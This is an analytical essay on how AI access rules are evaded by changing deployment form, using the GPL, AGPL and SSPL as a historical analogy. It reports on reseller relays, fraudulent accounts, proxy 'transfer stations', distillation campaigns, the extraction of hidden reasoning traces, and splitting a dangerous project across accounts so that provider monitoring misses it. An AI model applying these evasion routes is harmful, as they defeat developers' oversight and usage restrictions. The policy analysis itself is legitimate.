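# How access rules for AI systems are circumvented by changing the deployment form

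## Access rules, deployment forms and how a change of form escapes a rule

An access rule for artificial intelligence limits who may use an AI model or what they may do with it. Governments write some of these rules, such as export controls on the chips that train models. Developers write others into their terms of service or build them into the way they offer a model. A rule usually names one act, called its trigger, such as handing over a file or opening an account, and applies when somebody performs that act. But people want a model for what it can do, and a company can often supply that capability without anyone performing the named act. The route by which a model's capability reaches its user is its deployment form. If the company changes the form, everyone may obey the rule while the capability still reaches the people or uses the rule was meant to block.

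The problem first arose in free software. The GNU General Public License (GPL) requires anyone who distributes copies of a program to provide the source code. Companies that ran modified programs on their own servers distributed no copies, so they didn't have to provide the source code.

### The forms a model can take

A trained AI model is a large file of numbers, called weights, whose values are set during training. A computer that has the file can turn a user's input into the model's output. Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, said the file for a leading model is probably several terabytes. Whoever obtains it gets the model's abilities without the expert team, the months of research and the tens or hundreds of millions of dollars that went into training. They can also alter the model, including by removing its safeguards. Publication is permanent.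 The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that a hosting website can delete its copy, which deters casual users, but anyone who saved the file still has it.

The provider can instead keep the model file on its own servers and let customers use the model through an application programming interface, or API. The customer's software sends a request, the model runs on the provider's servers, and only the answer comes back. A chatbot app works in much the same way, except that a person types the requests. Many businesses use an API to build their own products, such as a coding assistant sold under their own name that runs on another company's model. This is called a wrapper product, and its users are customers of the business that sells it.

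Fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional data, usually to make it better at a particular task. Anyone who holds the weights can do it on their own machines. A customer without the weights can buy fine-tuning as a service. The customer uploads data, and the provider trains an adjusted version and serves it through the API. The provider keeps the weights throughout.

Distillation is an ordinary technique in which a developer trains a separate "student" model on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Today, developers often prompt the teacher for answers in bulk and use them as training data. Google makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models, as Toner told the senators. A student model has its own weights, and its maker can run, sell or publish it.

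Researchers have usually arranged these options on a scale from closed to open. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) has six levels: fully closed, staged, hosted, API, downloadable and fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar scale, with a separate level for fine-tuning through an API. Neither has a level for wrapper products or distilled students. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) observes that work in this tradition concerns decisions a developer makes about its own interface, which probably explains the omission. Another company decides to build a wrapper or train a student, and the original model's developer may not know about it.

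### Four parts of an access rule

Any access rule has an object it covers, an act that triggers it, a person it binds, and a party able to see a breach. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, the contract for businesses that use its Claude models, has all four. It covers the hosted service. It forbids, among other things, building a competing product, training a competing model, reselling the service without approval and reverse-engineering it. It binds the customer who accepted the terms and makes that customer responsible for everything that happens under its account. Anthropic is the party able to see a breach. It may ask customers to verify their identity and their use, and may suspend access if it reasonably believes that they or their users have broken the rules.

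A change of deployment form can alter any one of these and leave the rest standing.

A change of deployment form can avoid an access rule by changing the object that users access. A rule against exporting weights covers a file, so a hosted service can give a foreign user the same model's answers without the file crossing a border. Terms that govern a hosted service also don't cover a student model that runs on someone else's computers, even if all of its training data came from that service.

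In one version of OpenAI's *Business Terms*, customers could not use the model's output to develop competing models, but they could use it to fine-tune models inside OpenAI's own service. The customer does nearly the same thing in both cases, training one model on another's answers, but whether it breaches the terms depends on whose servers host the resulting model. The distinction makes sense for OpenAI, which keeps control of a model hosted on its servers and earns money from it.

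Resale separates the person using the model from the account holder. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, with Ibrahim Dagher and Kevin Xiao, 2026) describes about six tenants of a Beijing office building who sell access to Claude and ChatGPT. The American companies ban the use of these models in China, so the resellers forward each request through accounts registered abroad. Their customers query the same model in the same way, but only the account holder has agreed to the company's terms.

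Finally, a change of form can affect who sees how a system is used. The provider may lose the information it needs to enforce its contract, even while every term stays in force. In a joint advisory on distillation by Chinese companies, three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) describe third-party aggregators that automatically obscure data about their users, and a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations" that relay requests and make them hard to trace.

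The amount of capability that survives a change of form varies. A wrapper product or a reseller can deliver the original model. A fine-tuned version may be better than the original at the task its owner cares about. It is less clear how much capability a distilled student retains, because distillation cannot copy a whole model, though it lets a developer speed up or skip parts of building one. Toner thought it unlikely in April 2026 that distillation was the main reason Chinese developers keep up with American ones, whereas the NSA, CISA and FBI in September called it the core of those companies' development strategy. A rule that doesn't prevent distillation has a serious gap if the agencies are right, and a smaller one if Toner is.

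### Three rules that developers rely on

API-only access is the simplest access rule. The developer offers the model only as a hosted service and keeps the weights private. Because the rule only covers where the weights are kept, a company could follow it fully while selling access to anyone, without monitoring how they use it.

Toby Shevlane introduced structured access in 2022 as an alternative to publishing a model or withholding it, the choice AI laboratories then faced. A developer that publishes a model cannot know how people use it or stop them. If the developer withholds the model, outsiders cannot study it and nobody benefits from it. Under structured access, people use the model at arm's length. The developer must restrict how they use it and prevent them from escaping those restrictions by modifying or reverse-engineering the system.

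Shevlane's working example in *Sharing Powerful AI Models* is GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI. Researchers could send it inputs through an API and study the responses, and companies could build it into their products if OpenAI approved. OpenAI banned some uses, including targeted political advertising, and could enforce the bans by monitoring use and cutting off violators.

Shevlane's preference for cloud delivery follows from the two duties. When software runs on a user's own machine, the developer can neither watch what happens to it nor protect it from alteration. A developer who keeps the model can do both, and can also narrow or withdraw access if the model turns out to do serious harm. This last ability matters to Shevlane because of the "Collingridge dilemma", the theory that by the time a technology's effects are apparent, they are already irreversible.

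The two duties conflict somewhat with the rest of the proposal. Shevlane wanted outside researchers to have deeper access than a plain input-output interface, and counted fine-tuning on users' own data among the improvements OpenAI had already made. But fine-tuning modifies the model, so it fits within structured access only as long as customers cannot use it to undo the restrictions, and whether they can depends on the service. Approved products raise a similar difficulty, since the developer vets the company that builds the product and then relies on that company to know its own users.

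A distillation restriction is a contract term, licence, law or technical measure that forbids or hinders unauthorised distillation. For example, OpenAI's *Services Agreement* bars customers, with some exceptions, from using output to develop competing models, and from permitting their end users to do so. The same clause separately bans reverse engineering. A careful drafter would want both bans, because someone who distils a model does not modify it and need not find out how it works inside. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) describes the model as still a black box to the distiller. A developer could therefore meet both of Shevlane's duties, read narrowly, and still find a competitor training on its model's answers.

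### One coding model in five forms

Suppose a developer trains a model that writes software and intends to apply all three rules to it. The table shows the model in five deployment forms. The fine-tuned version comes from the developer's own fine-tuning service. If a customer instead downloaded the weights and fine-tuned them, the first row would apply.

| Form | Who holds the weights | Who knows the end user | API-only access | Structured access | Distillation restriction |
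|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | Everyone who downloads them | Possibly nobody | Gone | Gone, though licence terms may remain | Survives only as a licence condition, with nobody placed to see a breach |
| API | The developer | The developer, if the account details are true | Applies | Applies | Applies to the account holder |
| Inside another firm's product | The developer | The other firm | Applies | Applies to the other firm, and to its users only through that firm | Binds the other firm, which has to hold its own users to it |
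| Fine-tuned version | The developer | The developer knows its customer; the customer knows anyone it serves in turn | Applies | Limits on use still apply, but the developer now permits some modification | Applies to the new version's outputs |
| Distilled student | The student's maker, while the developer keeps the original weights | The student's maker, if anyone | The developer still complies, but the student is outside the rule | Applied while the maker was querying the teacher; does not reach the student | Binds whoever held the account; may not reach people who later use the student |

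The API-only column stands out because the developer satisfies that rule in four of the five rows, including the last, where a rival has a coding model trained on answers from the developer's model. Outsiders therefore learn little about who can use a model's capabilities from knowing that its weights are private. Structured access weakens more gradually, because it depends on the developer knowing whom it is dealing with, and each intermediary reduces that knowledge.

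A distillation restriction works only while somebody is collecting the teacher model's outputs. After that, the developer may have a claim against a person or a company, but it cannot suspend the student model, correct it or see who uses it. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) argues that student models are also unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, and Sokhansanj treats the question as unsettled, recommending that a US government testing body study whether distillation transfers safeguards or removes them.

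Real cases can also combine rows. A firm might fine-tune a model through the developer's service, put the result in its own product and sell that product through a reseller. The end user is then three contracts away from the developer.

### Lawful design, breach of contract and fraud

"Circumvention" is a poor name for all of this because much of it is legal. Anthropic's terms expressly permit businesses to build products on Claude, and Google breaks no rule by distilling its own models. Academics routinely distil commercial models in their research, which Toner describes as largely accepted as long as they aren't trying to make a commercial competitor. A lawful design can still defeat a rule's purpose, as happened with the GPL, but then the rule is at fault and should be rewritten.

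A company that opens an account in its own name, pays its bills and trains a rival model on the answers (distillation) breaches terms like those of Anthropic and OpenAI. In the United States, this is generally not a computer crime. Sokhansanj explains that since the Supreme Court's 2021 decision in *Van Buren v. United States*, liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on whether users entered a part of a system that was closed to them, and an improper purpose is not enough. The practice seems to be common. In a trial against OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk testified that his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models at least to some extent, and that AI companies generally do this to one another.

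Fraud also involves deceiving the provider about who is using the model. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, in breach of its terms and regional restrictions. The law may be more useful in such cases. Sokhansanj thinks using false accounts or proxies to get around a cut-off could fall under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, considers violations of the act likely in campaigns of this size, but adds that prosecutors often cannot reach people in China.

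The training step can be identical in all these cases, so nobody can tell from the student model alone whether its maker acted lawfully. That depends on what the maker had agreed to and how it got access. Companies tend to use terms that don't separate these cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, from September 2026, defines adversarial distillation as the systematic, unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train or improve another. This definition covers both a customer who breaks an agreement while using a genuine account and an operator of fake accounts.

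The campaign OpenAI reported does not fit neatly under either heading. Its operators wanted reasoning traces, the text a model writes before its answer, which OpenAI withholds from users. They manipulated their exchanges with the model so that it would reproduce this hidden text, without breaking encryption or getting into a database. Two months earlier, Sokhansanj had argued that ordinary outputs are hard to treat as trade secrets because any account holder can see them. Sokhansanj allowed that full, non-public reasoning would be different, but saw no evidence that distillers were getting it.

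## How hosted software escaped the GPL, and what the later licences fixed

The companies that hosted GPL software broke no agreement and deceived nobody, because the licence allowed what they did. The Free Software Foundation (FSF), the charity that publishes the GPL, publicly backed another organisation's fix in 2002. It published its own in 2007, but in a separate licence that developers could choose whether to use.

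The GPL is the best-known copyleft licence. Programmers write source code, which people can read and edit, and then convert it into a form that computers can run but people can barely read. If a company distributes only the converted form, the program is very hard for anyone else to change. Copyleft licences prevent this by requiring anyone who distributes a copy to make its source code available under the same licence, so that other programmers can build on any changes.

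### Why a server operator owed nothing

Suppose a company improves a GPL program for managing customer records and sells access to it over the internet. The Free Software Foundation's *GNU General Public License v2.0 only* (1991), known as GPLv2, lets the company change its own copy and run it without restriction. The licence doesn't cover the results that customers receive, unless they contain part of the program. The company doesn't have to share its source code with anyone, because that duty starts only when somebody distributes or publishes the program, and the company's only copy is still on its server.

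The FSF agrees with this reading. Under its published answer on this case, which Godefroy (2018) updated in *www/licenses gpl-faq.html*, the company does not have to release its changes, because the GPL lets people modify a program and use their version without ever distributing it. If the website also sends GPL code to run in the visitor's browser, the company is distributing that code and must share its source. In the previous answer, the FSF had conceded that running a program for the public is hardly private use, and that a licence could legitimately require the source code.

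Programmers called this hosted-software gap the "ASP loophole", after application service providers, an early name for companies that sold software over a network. The word "loophole" is a little unfair to the drafters. eWeek's *Last of the GPL Licenses Goes to Version 3* (2007) points out that when they wrote GPLv2, people got their software on floppy disks or tape and nobody ran applications over the internet. *The Affero GPLv3* (2013), the abstract of a Southern California Linux Expo talk by the free-software activist Bradley Kuhn, also rejects the word, but adds that the gap makes the GPL about as permissive for online applications as the BSD licences, which let companies keep their changes secret.

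The people who wrote the original code lost out. The Open Source Initiative's *GNU Affero GPL version 3 and the “ASP loophole”* describes a developer who releases a program for running a web service. A competitor can download it, improve it and launch a rival service without contributing anything back. In 2008, Francis Buono and McLean Sieverding, two lawyers at Willkie Farr & Gallagher, named Google as the leading example. They said it had built a multi-billion-dollar business on GPLv2 code without having to share its most significant improvements. They accepted that this did not violate the licence.

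### The first Affero licence

Henry Poole, a technology entrepreneur, discussed the gap with Richard Stallman, the FSF's founder, in Amsterdam in 2000. The following year Poole founded Affero, a web service that let members of online communities rate one another's contributions and donate to charities. He wanted to let other companies reuse Affero's code, but not hide their improved versions on their own servers, so he asked the FSF for help.

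Kuhn, then at the FSF, suggested borrowing from the quine, a program that prints its own source code. A web program could include a link for downloading its source code, and the licence could forbid anyone who modified the program from removing the link. GPLv2 had set a precedent by requiring people who modified some interactive programs to make them display a copyright notice at startup. In *stet and AGPLv3* (2007), Kuhn recalls having to explain quines to Eben Moglen, the FSF's lawyer, who later described the licensing idea as his own.

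Affero (2002) published a version of GPLv2 with an added section 2(d), which applied to programs that were intended for use over a network and already let users request the source code. Anyone who modified such a program had to keep that feature and offer users the complete source code of the modified version. The Free Software Foundation (2002) announced its support on 19 March and said it was considering the same provision for GPLv3.

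The clause imposed no duty if the original programmer had not built in a download feature, because later programmers then had nothing to preserve. It also required transmission by HTTP, the web's protocol, which tied the rule to one technology. Two days after the announcement, Cavalier (2002) complained in a mailing-list post, *Affero GPL. Big loophole?*, that operators had to offer an opportunity to request the source code, but that nothing clearly compelled them to send it.

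### Why GPLv3 left the gap open

While drafting GPLv3, the FSF first tried an optional rule. Clause 7(b)4 of the second draft would have let individual developers require operators to offer source code to network users. The FSF dropped the clause from the third draft in March 2007.

In its published rationale for that draft, the Free Software Foundation described two groups of critics it could not satisfy at once. It had known that many commercial users would oppose a compulsory rule, but was surprised that they also opposed an optional one. Their software suppliers and a number of developers did too. Many feared that GPLv3 would have to accept a large number of slightly different conditions, with unpredictable commercial consequences. The other group wanted the gap closed and was disappointed that the rule was optional, but the foundation thought a compulsory rule in the GPL itself would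 be "too drastic".

The clause also posed a technical problem because it required programmers to maintain particular ways of delivering source code. Smith (2007) asked in *GPLv3 and Software as a Service* what would happen if somebody rewrote a program to communicate through DNS, the internet's address-lookup system, which is poorly suited to sending files. Smith, who worked for the FSF, announced that a separate Affero licence would avoid such problems. Companies that disliked the rule could "just blacklist the AGPL".

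Buono and Sieverding suspected that the FSF had another motive, which was that it needed support from Google and other powerful companies to get the rest of GPLv3 through. Their article is hostile to the foundation, and they present this only as the most likely explanation. They do quote Moglen as telling Google that all it had left were "ethical and community responsibilities" to return changes that were not critical to its business. The FSF's own account also gives commercial opposition a large part in the decision, so the two versions differ mainly over whether the foundation was making a reasonable compromise. Google did take up the invitation to blacklist, refusing to accept AGPL projects on its code-hosting site and citing the licence's "very little market share".

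The final GPLv3 made the earlier oversight an explicit policy. It defines "convey" as letting other people make or receive copies, and excludes "mere interaction with a user through a computer network" when no copy is transferred.

### What section 13 of the AGPL requires

The Free Software Foundation released the *GNU Affero General Public License version 3* (AGPLv3) on 19 November 2007. It is GPLv3 with a new paragraph in section 13, which requires any modified version of a program to prominently offer its source code to all users who interact with it over a computer network. The code must be available free of charge from a network server, by some customary means of copying software.

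The person who modifies the program therefore owes the source code to that version's remote users, and the original developer has no special right to it. GNU Project's *Why the Affero GPL* explains that the developer can get the code like any other user, by using the public service and downloading it. If only a few customers can use the service, the person who modified the program has no duty to show the developer anything.

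Having learned from the earlier attempts, the drafters wrote Section 13 without mentioning HTTP and made it apply even if the original program had no download feature. Some commenters worried that "interacting remotely" would include sending requests to a mail server. In *Rationale for the second draft of the GNU Affero GPL version 3*, brett (2007) replied that the FSF intended this. Narrower wording would have risked new loopholes or become obsolete as people invented other ways to use software. The drafters also required operators to share the source of necessary libraries, the reusable components a program relies on. Otherwise a company could have put all its changes in a library and kept them private.

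Section 13 still does not cover a company that runs the program unmodified. Kaufman, a commercial lawyer at Red Hat, writes in *Do I need to provide access to source code under the AGPLv3* that people often misunderstand this, and that the duty arises only where "you" have modified the software. The exemption makes some sense because a user can usually get an unmodified program from wherever the company got it. But Mitchell notes in *Reading AGPL* that a visitor to a website may not know which program it runs, let alone which version. The licence also defines modifying to include copying from a program in a way that requires copyright permission, so the exemption probably does not cover a company that builds AGPL code into its own application.

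The case is harder when one company modifies the program and gives it to another, which runs it for the public unchanged. Mitchell, a lawyer who writes software licences, thinks the operator could defend itself by saying that it modified nothing. According to the AGPL's preamble, the operator of a server must provide the source code of the modified version running there, but Mitchell expects a court to prefer the more specific wording of section 13. A reader who replied to Kaufman argued that Kaufman's interpretation had to be wrong because it would absurdly let any company avoid the licence by hiring a middleman. That is a good argument about the drafters' intent, but Mitchell's reading is closer to the text of the licence.

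Separate programs are outside the rule too. Section 5 lets a company combine an AGPL program with other software, for example on the same disk, without sharing the other software, provided that it is independent and the two do not form a larger program. A cloud company can therefore offer a database under the AGPL and keep its billing, backup and monitoring tools secret. Godefroy's update adds that placing programs in containers, which package software so that it runs in isolation, does not affect whether they count as separate. Mitchell considers it unclear how the rule applies when a company builds one large service out of smaller ones that call each other over a network.

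The rule may also miss software underneath the application. Synopsys, a software company, observes that users interact with an application, not with the operating system that supports it. Changes to the operating system would then probably never trigger section 13, even though one complaint about the original gap was that companies with huge server farms did not have to share their changes to Linux.

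The FSF could have avoided several of these problems by writing a rule for anyone who operates a network service. Mitchell, who was not one of the drafters, suspects that its principles kept it from doing so. The foundation holds that people must be free to run a program for any purpose, and it prefers to rely on copyright alone rather than treat its licences as contracts. Copyright clearly gives authors power over changes to their work, so the drafters imposed the duty on people who modify the program.

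### Control of the server, and the objection about use

Publishing the source code of a hosted program does not give its users control over the service. The GNU Project, the FSF's software project, acknowledges that the AGPL does not solve this problem. It calls it "Service as a Software Substitute" when people send their data to someone else's server to have their own computing done there. With the source code they could set up their own copy, but they still could not control the original server or find out what other programs on it do with their data. The project sees no sensible licence condition that would help, and advises people to refuse such services.

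Other critics think the AGPL already goes too far and regulates how people use software. Oliva's 2024 draft *Avoiding AGPL Abuse* gives the example of a shipping company whose server calculates routes and quotes prices to customers. Oliva regards this as the company's own computing, even though customers interact with the program. If the program is under the AGPL, the company must offer every customer the improvements it made for its own purposes. Oliva thinks this denies the company a freedom it deserves as a user. But if another company ran the same software as a service for many shipping firms, Oliva would want the AGPL's stricter terms to apply.

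Oliva doubts that a drafter could find words to separate the two cases, because it is sometimes hard to tell whose computing a program does. The distinction would also need a contract, since copyright does not give authors control over running a program. Oliva instead proposes that copyright holders promise not to enforce section 13 against companies doing only their own computing.

The objection is right about the practical effect, because a company that must modify an AGPL program before offering it to the public has to accept a condition on how it runs its service. The FSF can answer that the condition applies to the modification and that anyone may run the original freely. To give that answer, it has to exempt unmodified programs from the condition.

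### The Server Side Public License

Cloud companies can make a lot of money from a program they have barely changed. This became a problem for MongoDB, which had released its popular database of the same name under the AGPL. On 16 October 2018 it switched the database to its own licence, the Server Side Public License (SSPL), arguing that the scope of the AGPL's section 13 was unclear.

MongoDB kept most of the AGPL's text but rewrote that section. The new version, quoted in the forum discussion *The rise of the Server Side Public License (SSPL)*, applies to anyone who runs the program as a service for others, whether or not they have changed it. They must publish the source code of the whole service under the SSPL, including the management, monitoring, backup, storage and hosting software, and anything else someone would need to run the same service.

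The table compares what a cloud company would have to share under each licence.

| What the company does | GPLv3 | AGPLv3 | SSPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives customers copies of a modified program | Source code of the program | Source code of the program | Source code of the program |
| Runs a modified program as a public service | Nothing | Source code of the modified program, for its remote users | Source code of the whole service, for everyone |
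| Runs an unmodified program as a public service | Nothing | Nothing, on the usual reading | Source code of the whole service, for everyone |
| Runs separate backup and monitoring tools for that service | Nothing for the tools | Nothing for the tools | Source code of the tools too |
| Writes its own program that does the same job | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |

MongoDB submitted the SSPL to the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the organisation that decides which licences qualify as open source. The OSI had approved AGPLv3 in March 2008. During the SSPL review, Bruce Perens, who wrote the original Open Source Definition, argued that the licence violated the definition by discriminating against a field of activity, offering software as a service, and by imposing conditions on separate programs that a company used alongside the licensed one. The same two changes made the SSPL harder to avoid than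 the AGPL.

MongoDB withdrew its submission in March 2019. The Open Source Initiative's *The SSPL is Not an Open Source License* (2021) stated that MongoDB did so once it was clear that the licence would not be approved. It called the SSPL a "fauxpen" source licence, one that takes away users' rights while the company still calls its product open.

Mitchell (2019), in *SSPL Was Not Commons Clause*, disagreed with that verdict, arguing that the SSPL was fundamentally different from the Commons Clause, a licence addition that forbids selling the software. The SSPL lets a company sell a hosted service if it shares the source code, which is how copyleft has always worked. SonarSource's *What I learned from the Server Side Public License* casts more doubt on the motive behind the licence. A company that sells exemptions from its own licence has an incentive to make the licence frightening, and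 the essay quotes the developer Matthew Garrett as saying that every SSPL project sells such exemptions.

Mitchell's argument about the text is stronger. But a cloud company may not own all the software that the SSPL would require it to release. In that case, the condition in effect bans the company from offering the database unless it buys an exemption.

### MongoDB, Elastic and Redis

The change of licence had drawbacks for MongoDB. Debian, Red Hat and Fedora, which distribute versions of Linux, dropped the database. Amazon introduced DocumentDB, a proprietary service partly compatible with MongoDB. The SSPL could not prevent this, because a licence on MongoDB's code does not bind a company that writes its own.

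Elastic, the company behind the Elasticsearch search engine, adopted the SSPL in January 2021, alongside a licence of its own. According to *Righteous, Expedient, Wrong* (Mitchell, 2021), Elastic wanted to prevent Amazon from offering its software as a managed service. Amazon had not needed the hosted-software gap to keep its changes secret, because Elastic had previously used the Apache licence, which has no copyleft duty even for distributed copies.

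The new terms applied only to future versions. Amazon, with Red Hat, Aiven and other companies, developed the last version under the Apache licence into a separate product, or fork, called OpenSearch. Redis, another widely used database, similarly replaced its permissive BSD licence in March 2024 with a choice between the SSPL and its own licence. The Linux Foundation then started a fork called Valkey from the last BSD version.

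Both companies later returned to open source. Elastic added the AGPL as an option in 2024, and Redis did the same with Redis 8 on 1 May 2025. This was a substantial concession, because a cloud company that chooses the AGPL can host the software and keep its surrounding tools private. By then the forks already existed, and some developers complained that Redis had still not gone far enough. It is hard to know how much the forks influenced either company. The SSPL did not stop Amazon from offering similar services, but it may have made them more expensive to develop, which could have benefited Elastic and MongoDB.

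### Locked-down devices

Companies also defeated the purpose of the GPL while distributing copies and sharing source code. TiVo made digital video recorders that ran GPL software, and designed the hardware to reject modified versions. Owners could read and change the source code but could not run their modified versions on their recorders. Stallman called this "tivoization".

The FSF treated this more severely than hosting and put a rule against it in GPLv3 itself. A company that sells a "User Product" containing GPLv3 software must supply the information needed to install modified versions, including any authorisation keys. eWeek's *The GPL3 Draft 3 Arrives* reported that this requirement first appeared in the draft that removed clause 7(b)4.

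The rule covers only User Products, which are things people normally use for personal, family or household purposes, or things made for installation in a home. The maker of a purely industrial machine can still lock it. The maker of a household device can also lock it if nobody, including the maker, can install new software on it.

Myers's 2006 essay *The Affero Clause* compared hosting with tivoization, because in both cases people use a free program but cannot change the copy they are using. The AGPL is only a partial remedy for this, because it gives users the source code to run a modified version elsewhere, whereas the User Product rule lets them change the copy on their device.

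### Four predictions for AI access rules

This history gives some reason to expect four things with AI, but it cannot prove them because it involves only one family of licences and a few companies.

1. A rule tied to one act will fail where a company can deliver the same function without that act. GPLv2 depended on distribution, and hosting made distribution unnecessary. A rule that covers only the transfer of AI weights should similarly fail to stop people from using a hosted model. The alternative has to be practical, however. The gap in GPLv2 did little harm until running software over the internet became easy.

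2. A repair will cover only the form it names. The first Affero licence depended on an existing download feature, AGPLv3 depends on modification, and the rule on locked devices depends on a product being for household use. The SSPL covered much more, but Perens objected to that breadth and the licence never won the OSI's approval. Some AI licences have copied these repairs, for instance by treating hosted access as distribution, and they should have similar gaps.

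3. People will move to substitutes when a rule becomes expensive. Google refused AGPL projects, while Amazon built a compatible service in one case and helped to create a fork in another. Users of a restricted AI model could likewise move to a competitor's model or to one with public weights. The forks depended on earlier versions that anyone could legally keep using. A developer that has never published its weights leaves no such version behind, so replacing its model should be harder.

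4. Somebody must be able to see a breach before anyone can enforce the rule. In 2007 the developers of BusyBox, a set of GPL programs, sued Monsoon Multimedia for distributing their software without its source code. Monsoon's customers had copies that could serve as evidence. When a company secretly modifies an AGPL program on its own server, outsiders may see only an ordinary website. An AI developer would have the same difficulty with a student model that a competitor trained on its outputs and used only internally.

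### Hosting has the opposite role in AI

One major weakness of comparing copyleft with AI access control is that they have opposite aims. Hosting defeats copyleft, which aims to spread source code, because the code never leaves the server. For the same reason, hosting is the main tool of AI access control, which aims to contain a capability. The GNU Project objects to hosted services because users cannot control the computing, while Shevlane recommended structured access partly because it keeps that control with the developer.

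The author of a GPL program cannot inspect the server of a company that hosts it, but an AI developer that hosts its own model can monitor the requests it receives, although a reseller may conceal who sent them. The fourth prediction is therefore less of a problem for API-only access than it was for copyleft, as long as the capability stays on the developer's server.

If a developer publishes a model's weights, almost the same problem arises as with hosted software under the GPL. Another company can fine-tune the model and offer it as a service without giving anyone a copy, so licence conditions that apply only to those who distribute the model would not affect that company.

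Hosting is also less effective at containing an AI model's abilities than at keeping source code secret. Someone who saves enough answers from a hosted model can use them to train another model with some of the same abilities, whereas the saved results of a hosted customer-records program could not be used to train a copy of it. GPLv2 could leave most program output unrestricted because that output rarely contained any of the program. An AI developer that wants to contain a model's abilities also has to restrict what people do with its answers.

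## Wrapper products, resellers and proxy services

An AI developer that hosts its own model receives every request but often doesn't know who wrote it. The request may have come through a coding assistant, a cloud company or a reseller, each of which has information about the user that the developer doesn't. These intermediaries change who the developer's customer is, while the model and its weights stay where they were.

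### What the developer learns about a user

Suppose a programmer in Lyon asks an AI model to fix a bug, using the model developer's own app. The developer has the programmer's account and payment details and their network address, which shows roughly where they are. It can also review everything else they have asked.

If the programmer uses a wrapper product, the request goes first to the product company's server. The company usually adds its own instructions, then forwards the request with its API key, a secret code that identifies its account. The developer can still read the text, because the model has to process it, but sees the company's account and network address, which might be in Virginia. Only the company knows the programmer's name and location, and which of the day's requests were theirs, unless it shares this with the developer.

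A cloud marketplace takes over the whole customer relationship. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell access to Claude through their clouds. According to *Legal and compliance*, Anthropic's rules for its coding tool Claude Code, these customers contract with the cloud company and pay it. The cloud company therefore knows who they are and where their requests come from, while Anthropic learns only what the two companies have agreed to share.

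An aggregator such as OpenRouter sells access to many developers' models through one account. Its server forwards each customer's request, so a developer may see mixed traffic from thousands of unrelated people.

| Route | Identity the developer gets | Location it gets | Usage it can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own app or API | The account holder | The user's network address, unless disguised | The account's full history |
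| Wrapper product | The product company | The company's server | All the product's requests, but not which user sent which |
| Cloud marketplace | Whatever the cloud company shares | Whatever the cloud company shares | Depends on the agreement with the cloud company |
| Aggregator | The aggregator, plus any user details it passes on | The aggregator's server | Requests from many customers, mixed together |
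| Outside tool on a personal subscription | The subscriber | The subscriber's network address, if the tool runs on their computer | The account's full history |
| Transfer station | The holder of a borrowed, shared or false account | The relay's server | Pieces of many people's use, spread over changing accounts |

The text of a request usually reaches the developer intact, so the developer can still refuse an obviously dangerous question from an anonymous user. Harm that only becomes apparent across many requests is harder to notice. Anthropic's Clio system looks for patterns across accounts, and it once found a network of automated accounts producing search-engine spam. Qian (2026), a research associate at the Oxford China Policy Lab, points out that spam is repetitive. A dangerous project split into individually harmless requests across several accounts would be much harder to find.

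### Authorised products and the end of the contract chain

Under Anthropic's commercial terms, customers and their users must follow Anthropic's usage policy and its policy on supported regions. But the users of a wrapper product usually have a contract only with the company that sells it.

Anthropic makes the product company financially responsible for its users' behaviour. If a third party sues Anthropic because a user broke the usage policy, the product company must defend the case and cover the cost. The terms normally cap each side's liability at twelve months of fees, but the cap doesn't apply to this obligation. This liability and the risk of suspension give a company with a real business to lose good reason to copy Anthropic's rules into its own terms and look for violations.

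The arrangement is weaker at identifying users. The clause that lets Anthropic verify a customer's identity doesn't mention the customer's users. Some of those users may be businesses with users of their own, and each further contract depends on the one before it. If a person three contracts away breaks the rules, Anthropic can ask the first company to find them, or it can suspend that company, which also cuts off all its other users. Anthropic probably can't sue the person for breach of contract, because they have no contract with Anthropic.

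Anthropic has a tighter rule for Claude Code. A company may install the tool in its own product, but it may not pay for its users' Claude usage or resell it. Each user has to sign in with their own Anthropic or cloud account and pay directly. The company can still offer its product, and Anthropic or the cloud provider knows who each user is. This is less convenient because the company can't offer its customers a single bill.

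### Third-party tools on consumer subscriptions

With some outside tools, the subscriber pays Anthropic directly rather than through a reseller, and the dispute is over which software they use to send requests.

Anthropic sells personal subscriptions at a flat monthly price, up to $200 for one of its Max plans. A heavy user of Claude Code could use more than $1,000 worth of computing a month at API prices. Tools such as OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, let subscribers sign in with their personal plans and run long automated jobs, including overnight, which meant Anthropic was supplying computing on an industrial scale at the price of a personal subscription.

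On 9 January 2026 Anthropic blocked outside tools that identified themselves to its servers as Claude Code. The block also led to bans on some innocent accounts, and Anthropic said it was reversing those bans. OpenCode responded with its own $200 plan, which used a business API connection, and announced a partnership with OpenAI. Cloud companies similarly moved to substitutes when software companies tightened their licences, but that took years rather than weeks.

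The written rule caused a second argument in February. Engineer's Codex, a software newsletter, reported that Anthropic's documentation now banned using subscription logins in any other product, tool or service. Developers were furious, and Anthropic replied that nothing had changed. Under the current, more careful wording, subscription logins are for ordinary use of Claude Code and Anthropic's other apps, and developers of other products must use API keys or a cloud provider. They may not offer a Claude login in their own software or route requests through their users' subscriptions. A subscriber can still sign in to an unmodified copy of Claude Code that another company hosts.

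This rule is mostly about price. It applies even to subscribers in supported countries who ask for nothing harmful, and they can send the same requests through the API if they pay more. The rule also has some security value, because flat-rate subscriptions are a cheap way for people who shouldn't have access to get it. The NSA, CISA and FBI accuse Chinese AI companies of buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers. They advise American companies to watch for accounts whose usage is out of proportion to their subscription.

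### Transfer stations

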